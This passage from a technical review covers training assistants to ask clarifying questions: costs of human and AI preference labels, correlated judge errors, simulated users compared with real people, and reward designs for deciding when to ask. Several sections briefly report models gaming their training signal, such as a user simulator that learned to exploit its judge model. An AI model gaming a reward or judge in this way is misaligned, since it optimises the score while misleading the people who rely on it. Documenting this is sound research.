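Real chat logs fit this picture only in part. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants in ChatGPT and Bing Chat logs asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6%. But people who played the assistant in another dataset also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, though on different tasks. The difference was much larger for replies that went beyond what the user had asked for, which made up 45% of the models' turns and 5% of the turns by people in the assistant's role, as one would expect if training favours replies that look complete.

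More recent work suggests that models can notice ambiguity without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, models typically gave one in more than 95% of responses, and even the Claude models, which requested clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie blame training rewards but did not test this. Their prompt may also have discouraged clarifying questions, since it requested an answer. Most models did worse on the clear questions, so some of the apparent recognition is just a tendency to call questions ambiguous. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

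### What AI feedback costs

Liu and colleagues describe Constitutional AI, an influential form of AI feedback in which a model drafts a reply, criticises it against a list of written principles and revises it, and another model learns from the revisions. An AI evaluator then picks the better of two new replies, and its choices train a reward model as human choices would. The reward model is therefore fitted to the probability that the evaluator prefers reply A, rather than the probability that a person does, and any difference between the two passes into it. If the evaluator sees only the two replies, it has no information about what the question would have led to, the same information a human rater lacks.

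The main appeal of AI labels is that they are cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30. A synthetic one cost about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries, including the cost of generating the conversation.

Simulating the next turn is also cheap at these prices. One request with four users and six candidate questions requires 24 exchanges. If each exchange needs two short calls to a small model, with about 300 tokens (word pieces) in and 50 out, the label costs about a tenth of a cent at the rates Banerjee and colleagues used for an 8-billion-parameter model. People who spent 30 seconds on each exchange would need 12 minutes, which costs $2.40 at $12 an hour. The token counts and times are assumptions,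 but even large errors in them would leave simulation cheaper.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

A judge model's errors tend to be consistent, like the disagreements between the psychiatrists, so averaging does little to remove them. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B judge each pair of replies 32 times, with the replies in random order, and took the majority verdict. On helpfulness, 91.9% of the votes agreed with the majority for their pair. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 that the helpfulness dataset cost. Two votes per pair, one in each order, would have cut the total to about $80.

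The usual remedy is a panel of different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested one with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and an error meant disagreeing with the human majority. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

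where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If the errors are unrelated, nine judges are worth nine votes, and if they are identical, one. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 votes. However many judges with this correlation join the panel, it can never be worth more than 2.6.

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy as a panel, but the real panel reached 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. Judging sentences differs from judging replies, but the panel was again worth about two votes on a task that asked which of two replies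 was better.

Repeated votes from one model are worth even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels made up of a single Qwen3 model. Under Kohli's formula, 32 votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language-model judges, mostly made errors in the same places as those judges.

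The shared errors have known directions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that judge models tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own outputs, and that reward models also favour length. Swapping the order of the replies cancels the position effect but not the length effect. Length matters here because a clarifying question is usually shorter than an answer. The length effect varies by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded replies with filler and measured how strongly judges preferred the longer version. The preference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred the shorter version.

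A judge may also share the assistant's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have given the same answers. A judge that takes "football" to mean soccer would presumably accept Ronaldo as the answer and rate a clarifying question as unnecessary.

Consistent errors do more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation. Liu and colleagues write the true value of a reply as the reward model's score plus an error. Training favors replies with high scores, including those the reward model overrates, so the assistant produces more of them. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still train the assistant to give poor replies.

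Human labels have consistent errors too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from two preference datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the removed annotators' errors had been random, the verdicts should have stayed much the same. Replacing people with a model therefore exchanges one set of biases for another, but a single model can apply its biases to every label in the dataset.

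### Whether judges mark questions down

The direct evidence on how judges treat clarifying questions is thin and mixed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the related matter of how they respond to hesitant wording. When the worse of two replies was reworded to sound hesitant, Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose by 17.1%, which suggests that it penalises expressions of uncertainty. GPT-4o's accuracy changed much less. A clarifying question also admits uncertainty, but in order to resolve it, so judges may treat it differently.

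*CLAIM* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that raters do not always reject clarifying questions when judging them without seeing a later turn. The researchers trained a model to ask such questions and had GPT-5 compare its outputs with those of other models. GPT-5 saw only the request and the two outputs, and it preferred the trained model to most of its rivals. Three experts and a group of ordinary users broadly agreed with it on 100 examples per rival. The trained model's lead was smaller against stronger models, where raters often found both outputs equally useful because the rival had also asked a reasonable question. The examples came from two datasets built to test clarification, which probably contain more requests that obviously need a question than ordinary training data does.

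None of these studies ran a decisive test. Such a test would have the same judge choose between a direct answer and a good question of similar length, across requests that vary in ambiguity. Comparing its choices with the outcome of the next turn would show how often the judge rejects a question that would have led to a better result.

### Human and synthetic labels on the same budget

In a November 2026 study, Banerjee and colleagues compared what a fixed sum buys in human and synthetic data. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one or the other kind of comparison, for general helpfulness and for summarising. Budgets for both kinds were between $100 and $1,000, with an additional $13,000 budget for human data. For helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each trained model's replies with reference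 replies on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it preferred the trained model's reply.

Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rates levelled off or fell, and Olmo-3-7B's helpfulness rate dropped from 0.88 to 0.79 at $1,000. The researchers think data quality limited further gains, since every example came from the same small generator and the same judge.

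With up to $1,000 of data from the best human source, the models' helpfulness barely changed. With $13,000, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.59 with $13,000 of human data and 0.72 with synthetic data, and Qwen-2.5-7B at first fell from 0.41 without training to 0.20 after $300 of human labels.

The human sources also differed widely. Training on one of them, which inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse. Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, so knowing that a label came from people is little help in judging its quality.

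A model judged the results, and it may favour data that another model labelled. Banerjee and colleagues checked its judgements against those of two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the model agreed with one author 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. This suggests the model is generally accurate, but 50 comparisons are too few to reveal a modest bias towards synthetic data. Both kinds of label also compare final replies without a following turn, so the study shows how cheaply a team can buy ordinary preference labels, but not whether those labels reward a good clarifying question.

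Mixing human and model labels did not help. When 95–99% of a $13,000 budget went to human labels, the mixed data nearly always did worse than the better source alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had found much the same three years earlier, when a model trained on both kinds of feedback won only 48% of comparisons against one trained on human feedback alone. In both studies, people and models chose between finished replies. Zhang and colleagues instead had people record what different users would have wanted from the same request, and had models simulate the conversations that led to it.

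## Building a simulated user and checking it against people

A simulated conversation needs a request with something missing and a user who can supply it. Most builders get both from one complete request, as Pranav M R and colleagues did with their photo descriptions. The assistant gets a shortened, natural-sounding version, and the simulated user gets the missing details.

### Hiding part of a complete request

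*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) used this procedure to build AskBench from existing exam questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. One medical question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his electrocardiogram (ECG). In the shortened version, a patient has chest pain and the user wants a diagnosis "based on the ECG". The model that shortened the question also listed what it had removed: the patient's age and medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG details.

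The prompt for the model playing the user contains this list and an instruction to answer only the assistant's immediate question, in the model's own words. The same model also decides whether each assistant message is a question or a final answer, and grades the final answers. The assistant has three turns and must answer in the last one.

Choices at each step can mislead the assistant. The complete request can come from a person, an exam or a model. Pranav and colleagues used photo descriptions that people wrote to describe a picture rather than to request one. Exam questions have a known correct answer, but patients rarely describe chest pain the way an examiner would. Models can generate any number of requests, but the users they portray may differ from real people.

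The choice of what to hide matters more, because a hidden detail is worth asking about only if it changes the answer. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of their shortened questions and found the list of missing details complete or nearly complete in 45. They also found that some removed details did not decide the answer, and the benchmark's results suggest that this is common. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every listed detail in only 12% of its conversations but answered 57% of the questions correctly, so in at least 44% of conversations it was right without the full list. It may have guessed from multiple-choice options or recognised published questions, but many of the missing details were probably unnecessary. Rewarding an assistant for asking about unnecessary details teaches it to ask too many questions.

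The rewriting can also leave clues that information is missing. The shortened chest-pain question, for example, still mentions an ECG that the user hasn't provided. An assistant could learn to look for these clues instead of judging whether it needs the information. The training data should also include complete requests, so that asking isn't always the right response.

How the simulated user responds determines how much the assistant learns from each question and whether extra questions count against it. If the user volunteers facts, a vague "Can you tell me more?" gets everything, and the assistant has no reason to choose its questions carefully. If the user reveals only what the assistant asks for, the assistant has to collect facts one at a time that a real person might have mentioned together. If the user never loses patience, unlike the one in Pranav and colleagues' second version,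 the assistant can ask extra questions without losing reward unless the reward includes a penalty for them.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their choice of model to simulate the user mattered. They had two other models play the user in 50 conversations, and the replies scored about the same on measures of similarity. This shows the three models behave alike, but all three could differ from people in the same way.

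The procedure can hide only details that someone wrote down. If a photo description leaves out the weather, the assistant gets no reward for asking about it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden information is limited to the listed items and that their conversations do not capture goals that change partway through. Real users often haven't decided what they want, and a good question can make them think about something for the first time. A simulated user asked such a question has to say it doesn't know or invent an answer that the answer key won't reflect.

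### An early example with invented people

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) hid facts about the user but left the request intact. They took 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and had GPT-4 invent 110 people who might make them. They combined these into 25,000 pairs for training and 500 for testing. For each pair, GPT-4 used the person's description to write an ideal personalised answer. Mixtral played the person, and a small model, Mistral-7B, played the assistant, which could ask up to three questions.

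The method assumes that a good question brings out facts that make the ideal answer easier to predict. For each pair, the researchers generated ten conversations and kept the best one:

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\,\log p_{\text{base}}(g\mid t,s)$$

Here $t$ is the request, $s$ a conversation, $g$ the ideal answer, and $p_{\text{base}}$ the probability that the original, untrained assistant assigns to $g$ after the conversation. The researchers then trained the assistant to imitate its own questions from the winning conversations and repeated the process with the improved version.

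After two rounds, GPT-4 judged the trained assistant's answers better than the original's on 72% of the test tasks. When other models played the user, the best figures were 65% and 62%, so part of the improvement was specific to Mixtral. No people took part, and GPT-4 also created the users and wrote the ideal answers. A later version used ideal answers from a small model, Llama 3 8B, and scored 65%, against 66% for one that kept GPT-4's. This suggests that the method does not need a much stronger model to write the answers.

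Most of the gain behind the 72% win rate seems to come from making better use of the user's replies rather than from the questions themselves. When Andukuri and colleagues had the original assistant write the final answers, using conversations that the trained assistant had conducted, its win rate peaked at 57% and fell back to 50% after the third round.

Training the assistant to ask questions damaged its answers in two variants. An assistant trained only on the questions forgot how to answer and kept asking, so the researchers added its own earlier answers to the training data. When they added GPT-4's ideal answers instead, the assistant invented facts about the user, because those answers contained details that never came up in the conversation. The method also did not teach the assistant when to stop asking, because the researchers set the length of each conversation at random.

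The invented people were an odd sample of users because the prompt asked GPT-4 for creative characters who would suit a story with a complex plot. One of them, Zara, is an astrophysicist in the Andes who exchanges enigmatic letters with a stranger after receiving a message in a bottle. GPT-4's ideal answer to her about job interviews compares unexpected interview questions to these letters. A clarifying question that uncovers the letters would make this answer more predictable and could earn credit, although it would not help her prepare.

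### People and simulated users on the same tasks

The most direct check on simulated users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by a Carnegie Mellon team (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It uses τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Each task has a card describing what the customer wants, such as a return or a change of flight. The agent looks up records, follows company policy and makes changes, and a program then compares the final database with the expected one.

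A model normally plays the customer, but the researchers recruited 451 people to do it on 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, for 495 conversations in total, and each participant filled in a survey afterwards. Then 31 models played the customer on the same tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so differences in the results should come from the customers.

The researchers combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores:

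$$\text{USI}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\big)$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, how customers share information, clarification, and reactions to errors. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulated customer and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. MAE is the average gap between the model's survey ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

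Each $D$ score averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a count is $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the match is

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

which gives 100 when the two are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The next table compares GPT-4o with people on four of these counts. The last column applies the formula to the percentages.

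| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Uncertain wording | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| A change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached an index of 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling. The models did worst on communication style, where the best model scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

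For example, in a task about returning an air purifier, the person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. The person gave information only when the agent asked for it, and at one point just wrote "I am not sure". When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o put the same facts into full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number.

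People were also blunter than GPT-4o when the agent made mistakes. On a flight task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the person repeated "Wrong reservation" without explaining. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and told the agent to go ahead with something else. On another task, GPT-4o exaggerated its uncertainty, wondering whether it was "cursed with bad luck". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the patterns, so we can't tell from them how common such exchanges are.

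The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode", because they give complete information early and stay cooperative when things go wrong. An assistant learning to ask therefore gets little practice at working with partial information or deciding whether to ask again after an unhelpful reply. Separate tests with people are needed to measure how much this affects the finished assistant.

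### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Simulated users often rate conversations as well as take part in them. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that the people had rated, and gave higher scores for how the conversations felt. Its average score for whether the agent seemed human was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale. It was slightly stricter than the people about whether the agent had completed the task.

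The automatic database check disagreed with people far more. When it failed a run, participants judged the run a success 70.6% of the time. They also rated 33% of the runs it passed as failures or only partial successes. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same for runs it passed and runs it failed.

Customers cannot see the database and may believe an agent that has changed the wrong booking, so the 70.6% is not the check's error rate. The check can also be wrong, for example when the agent solves the problem in a way the check's designers did not expect. Later audits found faulty tasks and scores in this version of τ-bench. Someone with access to the database would have to review the disputed runs to find out which error is more common. Until then, a team that trains on the database check alone is optimising for something that users barely notice.

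### How far the comparison reaches

The participants were role-playing from a card and had no money or holiday at stake. A customer with a real problem might be more persistent, angrier or better informed. The participants all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. A model also screened the conversations and removed those with poor role-play or careless survey answers. In a check against one researcher's judgement, it wrongly rejected 6 of 40 good conversations. If the rejected people wrote in unusual ways, the remaining sample is more uniform than real customers are.

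The people talked with only one agent. When the researchers retested five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking stayed nearly the same, but they had no new conversations with people to compare the results with. Customer service may also differ from coding or medical advice, where users explain their problems at greater length.

The measurements are rough as well. Most of the counts came from simple word and pattern matching, and the score for reactions to errors includes every message in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A separate model trained to recognise formal language did confirm that the simulated customers were more formal. It classified 70% of their messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's.

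### Asking the model to act more human

As a remedy, Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and gave it to GPT-5-mini for 50 of the tasks. The prompt instructed the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | "Human" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
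| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt improved politeness and the pace of information, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The model had already expressed about as much uncertainty as people did, and it doubled that amount when told to express more. It was also told to show frustration, but it showed less emotion. The gap in the agent's success rate grew from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt may exist, but correcting one behaviour can make another worse.

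*AutoSim* (2026) found a similar result with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. It tried a short instruction to be terse, repeated automatic revision of the prompt, and examples of real messages. These changed the averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones, scoring at least 0.85, where 0.5 means guessing. Changing the model's weights closed the remaining gap.

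### Training a model to be the user

One likely reason prompts fail is that chatbots learn to be helpful and explicit, which users often are not. Several groups have therefore trained models to play users. Four early ones did badly in the Carnegie Mellon test, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, but the researchers think this was mainly because the models could not follow complicated instructions. One model, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

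*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used written criticism to train an 8-billion-parameter model called Ditto. Ditto makes a first attempt, a judge model explains what was wrong with it, and Ditto tries again with the criticism in its prompt. Reinforcement learning then compares both attempts in the same group, so Ditto gradually learns to do without the criticism. It averaged 0.726 on ten tests of simulating people, compared with 0.533 before training, 0.678 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.663 for GPT-5.4.

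Only two of the ten tests involve playing a chatbot's user. The others include playing characters from novels and predicting pupils' mistakes in mathematics. On those two tests, Ditto's lead over GPT-5.4 was larger (0.713 against 0.536, and 0.930 against 0.575). But GPT-5-nano gave the feedback in training and was also the judge in most of the evaluation, so some of the gain may come from Ditto learning to produce what GPT-5-nano scores highly.

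Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, based their reward on whether a judge model could tell a generated message from the one the real user had written. The judge gives a score $s$ from 1, when it is sure which message is real, to 7, when it is sure that the generated one is. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

so scores above 5 earn nothing extra. In early experiments without this cap, the model had learned to produce messages that the judge found more human than real ones, a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

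The researchers then recruited 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. Participants picked the generated one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. A 50% rate means people cannot tell the difference, so the Reddit result is ideal and the chatbot result is slightly too high. Simple imitation of real users had already reached 49% on chatbot conversations, which suggests that single messages are fairly easy to fake. The test did not cover whether the simulated user withholds hidden details over a whole conversation or answers questions about them correctly.

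*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulates users over whole conversations. The model first learned to predict what users write next. It then learned from conversations in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning taught it 13 awkward habits found in those reports, including gradually changing the goal, judging by unstated criteria, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. In this last stage, the model held practice conversations with a support agent. It earned more reward for showing a habit at a suitable moment and lost reward for describing the habit instead of acting it out.

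On one benchmark that measures how closely models resemble real users, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, while the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. The largest gains were in how it releases information and paces the conversation, which matter most for an agent learning to ask questions. Phan and colleagues also trained agents with this simulated user. These agents outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine other simulated users, but the researchers did not test them on people.

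Phan and colleagues also measured how difficult each simulated user made τ-bench. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on 82.4–84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the customer. With models trained to play users, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. The 63.6% is identical to the Carnegie Mellon figure, which came from the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers. The simulators' ranking by difficulty would still hold, but how much they differ from people would be uncertain.

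### Checking the checks

All these results depend on measures of realism, and simulated users can easily score well on some of them without being realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model gave simulated users 0.851 for quality and human reference dialogues 0.772. The scoring guide rewarded long conversations with many follow-ups, and the simulated users' conversations were longer and had more follow-ups. The two groups scored nearly the same on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length.

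In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the measures by planting ten faults in simulated users. Some users had instructions to approve broken work or favour one agent, while others had the wrong goal, had no requirements or had to reveal everything at the start. The conversations were based on real sessions in which people worked with an agent to build things such as web apps and games. A sound measure should score the faulty users lower than normal ones on the same sessions.

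The behavioural index from the Carnegie Mellon study detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and some of their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work. The index was designed for customer service, so it may have failed partly because the task was different. But it also compares averages over many conversations, so it can miss a simulated user that writes like a person on average but pursues the wrong goal.

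Zhou, Hsu and colleagues proposed their own set of measures, which also checks each simulated user against the particular person it stands for. It caught all ten faults, though the same team had chosen the faults and designed the measures. However, when the researchers cut conversations short, the simulated users scored higher for resemblance to real users as a group. The unaltered simulated users had been writing too many messages, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

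## Setting a reward for when to ask and what to ask

A simulated user supplies the replies in a practice conversation, but the reward determines what the assistant learns from them. The simplest reward scores only the final answer, not the questions the assistant asks along the way. It needs one correct answer per request, which many datasets already include.

Suppose the assistant asks which year the user means, then asks which currency they want although the table has only one, and then answers correctly. GRPO, the training rule that compares several attempts at the same request, computes one advantage for the whole conversation and applies it to everything the assistant wrote, so the pointless question about currency becomes more likely along with the useful one about the year. If the assistant had made an arithmetic mistake, both questions would have become less likely. These errors in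 assigning credit average out over many conversations, but only if the assistant asks often enough, and an assistant that never asks gets no signal about asking.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, ran into this problem in a game built from shopping dialogues. A user mentions an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant sees a list of the items this could mean. It can ask about one attribute at a time, such as brand or price, or name an item, which ends the game. The assistant's reward is 1 for naming the right item and −1 for naming a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question it asked. A script plays the user and always answers the questions correctly.

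The researchers first had Qwen2.5-7B imitate an oracle that knows the right item and asks the question that best narrows down the list. The model then asked the right number of questions in 98% of test games. Further training with GRPO did not improve it. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training games, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the games that needed more. Only about 9% of the training games needed more than one question, so the model had few chances to learn that a second question can help.

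A different design did better. The imitation model, now frozen, wrote one possible question and one possible answer at every turn, and a small trained component chose between them. To get this component started, the researchers copied the game at each turn of 150 training games and played it out both with an immediate answer and with a question first. The difference between the results directly measures the value of asking. This works only with a scripted or simulated user, because a real person can't be reset to the moment before they heard a question.

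The finished system matched the imitation model's reward (0.940 against 0.938), and over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was possible. That rule is right for this game because, with two items left, guessing earns 0 on average and asking a question that identifies the right one earns 0.9. But the game contains almost no ambiguity too minor to be worth asking about, so it cannot test whether a model would leave such ambiguity unresolved.

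### Scoring a question by its reply

CIGAsk, the method behind Li and colleagues' results on financial tables, scores each question from the transcript, without replaying anything. It uses a frozen model, whose weights stay the same throughout training, to measure how probable the correct answer is with the user's reply in the conversation and with the reply deleted. The score is

$$IG = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^{*}\mid h,q,o)\;-\;\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^{*}\mid h,q)$$

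where $y^{*}$ is the correct answer, $h$ the conversation so far, $q$ the question, $o$ the user's reply and $P_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen model's probability.

In the example about the operating loss carryforward, the trained assistant asked which period the user meant and learned that it was 2019. If this reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Li and colleagues multiply the score by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.42. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeated the request. A reply like that barely changes the probability, so the reward is close to zero.

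The score measures information about the correct answer, which is close to the value of asking but not the same. Because the score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, a reply that raises the correct answer from 1% to 5% earns a reward of 0.48, more than the reply in the example, although the assistant will probably still be wrong. Li and colleagues limit this effect by capping the score at 2 nats, so no question can earn more than 0.6. A misleading reply can reduce the reward by at most 0.15.

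The calculation could also score a question answered by a real person instead of a simulated user, as long as someone knows the correct final answer.

Freezing the scoring model seems to matter. When Li and colleagues let the assistant score its own questions while it was still being trained, its F1 (the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones) on PACIFIC fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests.

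The score on its own cannot teach the assistant when to ask. Before each update, the method subtracts the average score of all questions asked about the same request and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Questions that scored above average become more likely and the others less likely, even those that helped a little. These increases and decreases cancel out, so the score doesn't teach the assistant to ask more often overall. If the five attempts at a request contain only one question between them, its score equals the average and has no effect. The division also largely cancels the 0.3 weight.

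### What the ambiguity bonus teaches

Li and colleagues encourage the model to ask by adding a bonus, based on the ambiguity label, to the score for the final answer.

| Request | Assistant asks at least once | Assistant asks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The assistant doesn't see the label, so it has to act on its own estimate $p$ of the chance that the request is ambiguous. Leaving the answer score aside, asking earns more on average when

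$$0.3p-0.3(1-p) \;>\; -0.3p$$

which simplifies to $p > 1/3$. If silence on a clear request also earned +0.3, the right-hand side would be $0.3(1-p)-0.3p$ and the threshold would be one half. Withholding that reward therefore makes the assistant readier to ask. The size of the bonus drops out of both calculations and matters only in relation to the answer score.

A threshold of one third implies a penalty for interrupting the user. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an ambiguous request has two equally likely meanings. Asking a question then raises the expected score by 0.5 if the request is ambiguous and by nothing if it is clear. At a one-third chance of ambiguity, the average gain is about 0.17, so the bonus implies a penalty of one sixth of a correct answer. Li and colleagues chose the bonus by comparing three sizes and keeping the one that worked best, not by deriving the penalty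 from anything users said or did.

The bonus is also the same whether the assistant asks one question or three, the maximum in training, so questions after the first carry no penalty.

The real threshold is probably a little different from 33%, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of attempts. Asking earns 0.6 more than not asking on an ambiguous request and 0.3 less on a clear one. If all the answers in a group score the same, the division makes these two gaps equal and the threshold moves back to one half. If the answer scores vary a lot, they account for most of the standard deviation, and the gaps stay more unequal. But if asking also raises the expected F1 by 0.1, the threshold before any division falls from 33% to 22%.

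### Results on PACIFIC

CIGAsk raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on PACIFIC from 0.581 after imitation alone to 0.795. Li and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the extra rewards.

| Reward | F1 | F1 when it asked | Ambiguous requests it asked about | Clear requests it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, question score and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Answer and question score | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
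| Answer and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Consistent with the formulas, the bonus accounts for most of the asking, and the question score mainly improves the answers that follow. The bonus also seems to improve the form of the questions. Without it, about twice as many questions failed, usually because the assistant supplied its own answer or merely restated the request. The question score mattered more for the smaller 3B model. Without that score, the model asked about as often, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero.

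The differences in F1 are less certain because every figure comes from a single run. F1 was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1 and 0.703 with a bonus of 0.5, both lower than the 0.736 without a bonus. It is hard to see why a small or large bonus would do harm when a medium one helps, so chance differences between runs may be as large as some of the effects in the table. The rise in asking from 17% to 87% is too big to explain by chance.

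The assistant asks about 26% of clear requests and 87% of ambiguous ones, but clear requests are much more common. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, as in PACIFIC, then for every 1,000 questions the assistant would ask about roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous requests and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of the users it interrupts would therefore have made a clear request. This figure is calculated here and not reported by Li and colleagues.

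With the same settings, a version based on Gemma-2-9B over-asked less. It asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774. On the same assumption, about one in six of its interruptions would be unnecessary. A version based on Zephyr-7B asked for clarification on 71.2% of ambiguous requests and 4.4% of clear ones. The same reward can therefore have very different effects depending on the starting model, and a threshold derived in theory is a poor guide to how often a trained assistant will interrupt people.

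The Qwen version also asked less often on unfamiliar material. On two sets of trivia and search questions it had not trained on, it asked about 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, and its direct answers were about as good as the original model's.

### A simulated user that gives wrong replies

The question score depends on the user's reply, so a poor simulated user can give a good question a low score. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and told it to reveal one detail at a time, never state a figure, and ask for specifics when a question was vague. They then repeated the experiment with two smaller models playing the user.

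| Model playing the user | F1 | F1 when it asked | Ambiguous requests it asked about | Correct replies in a check of eight cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 85.6% | 8 |
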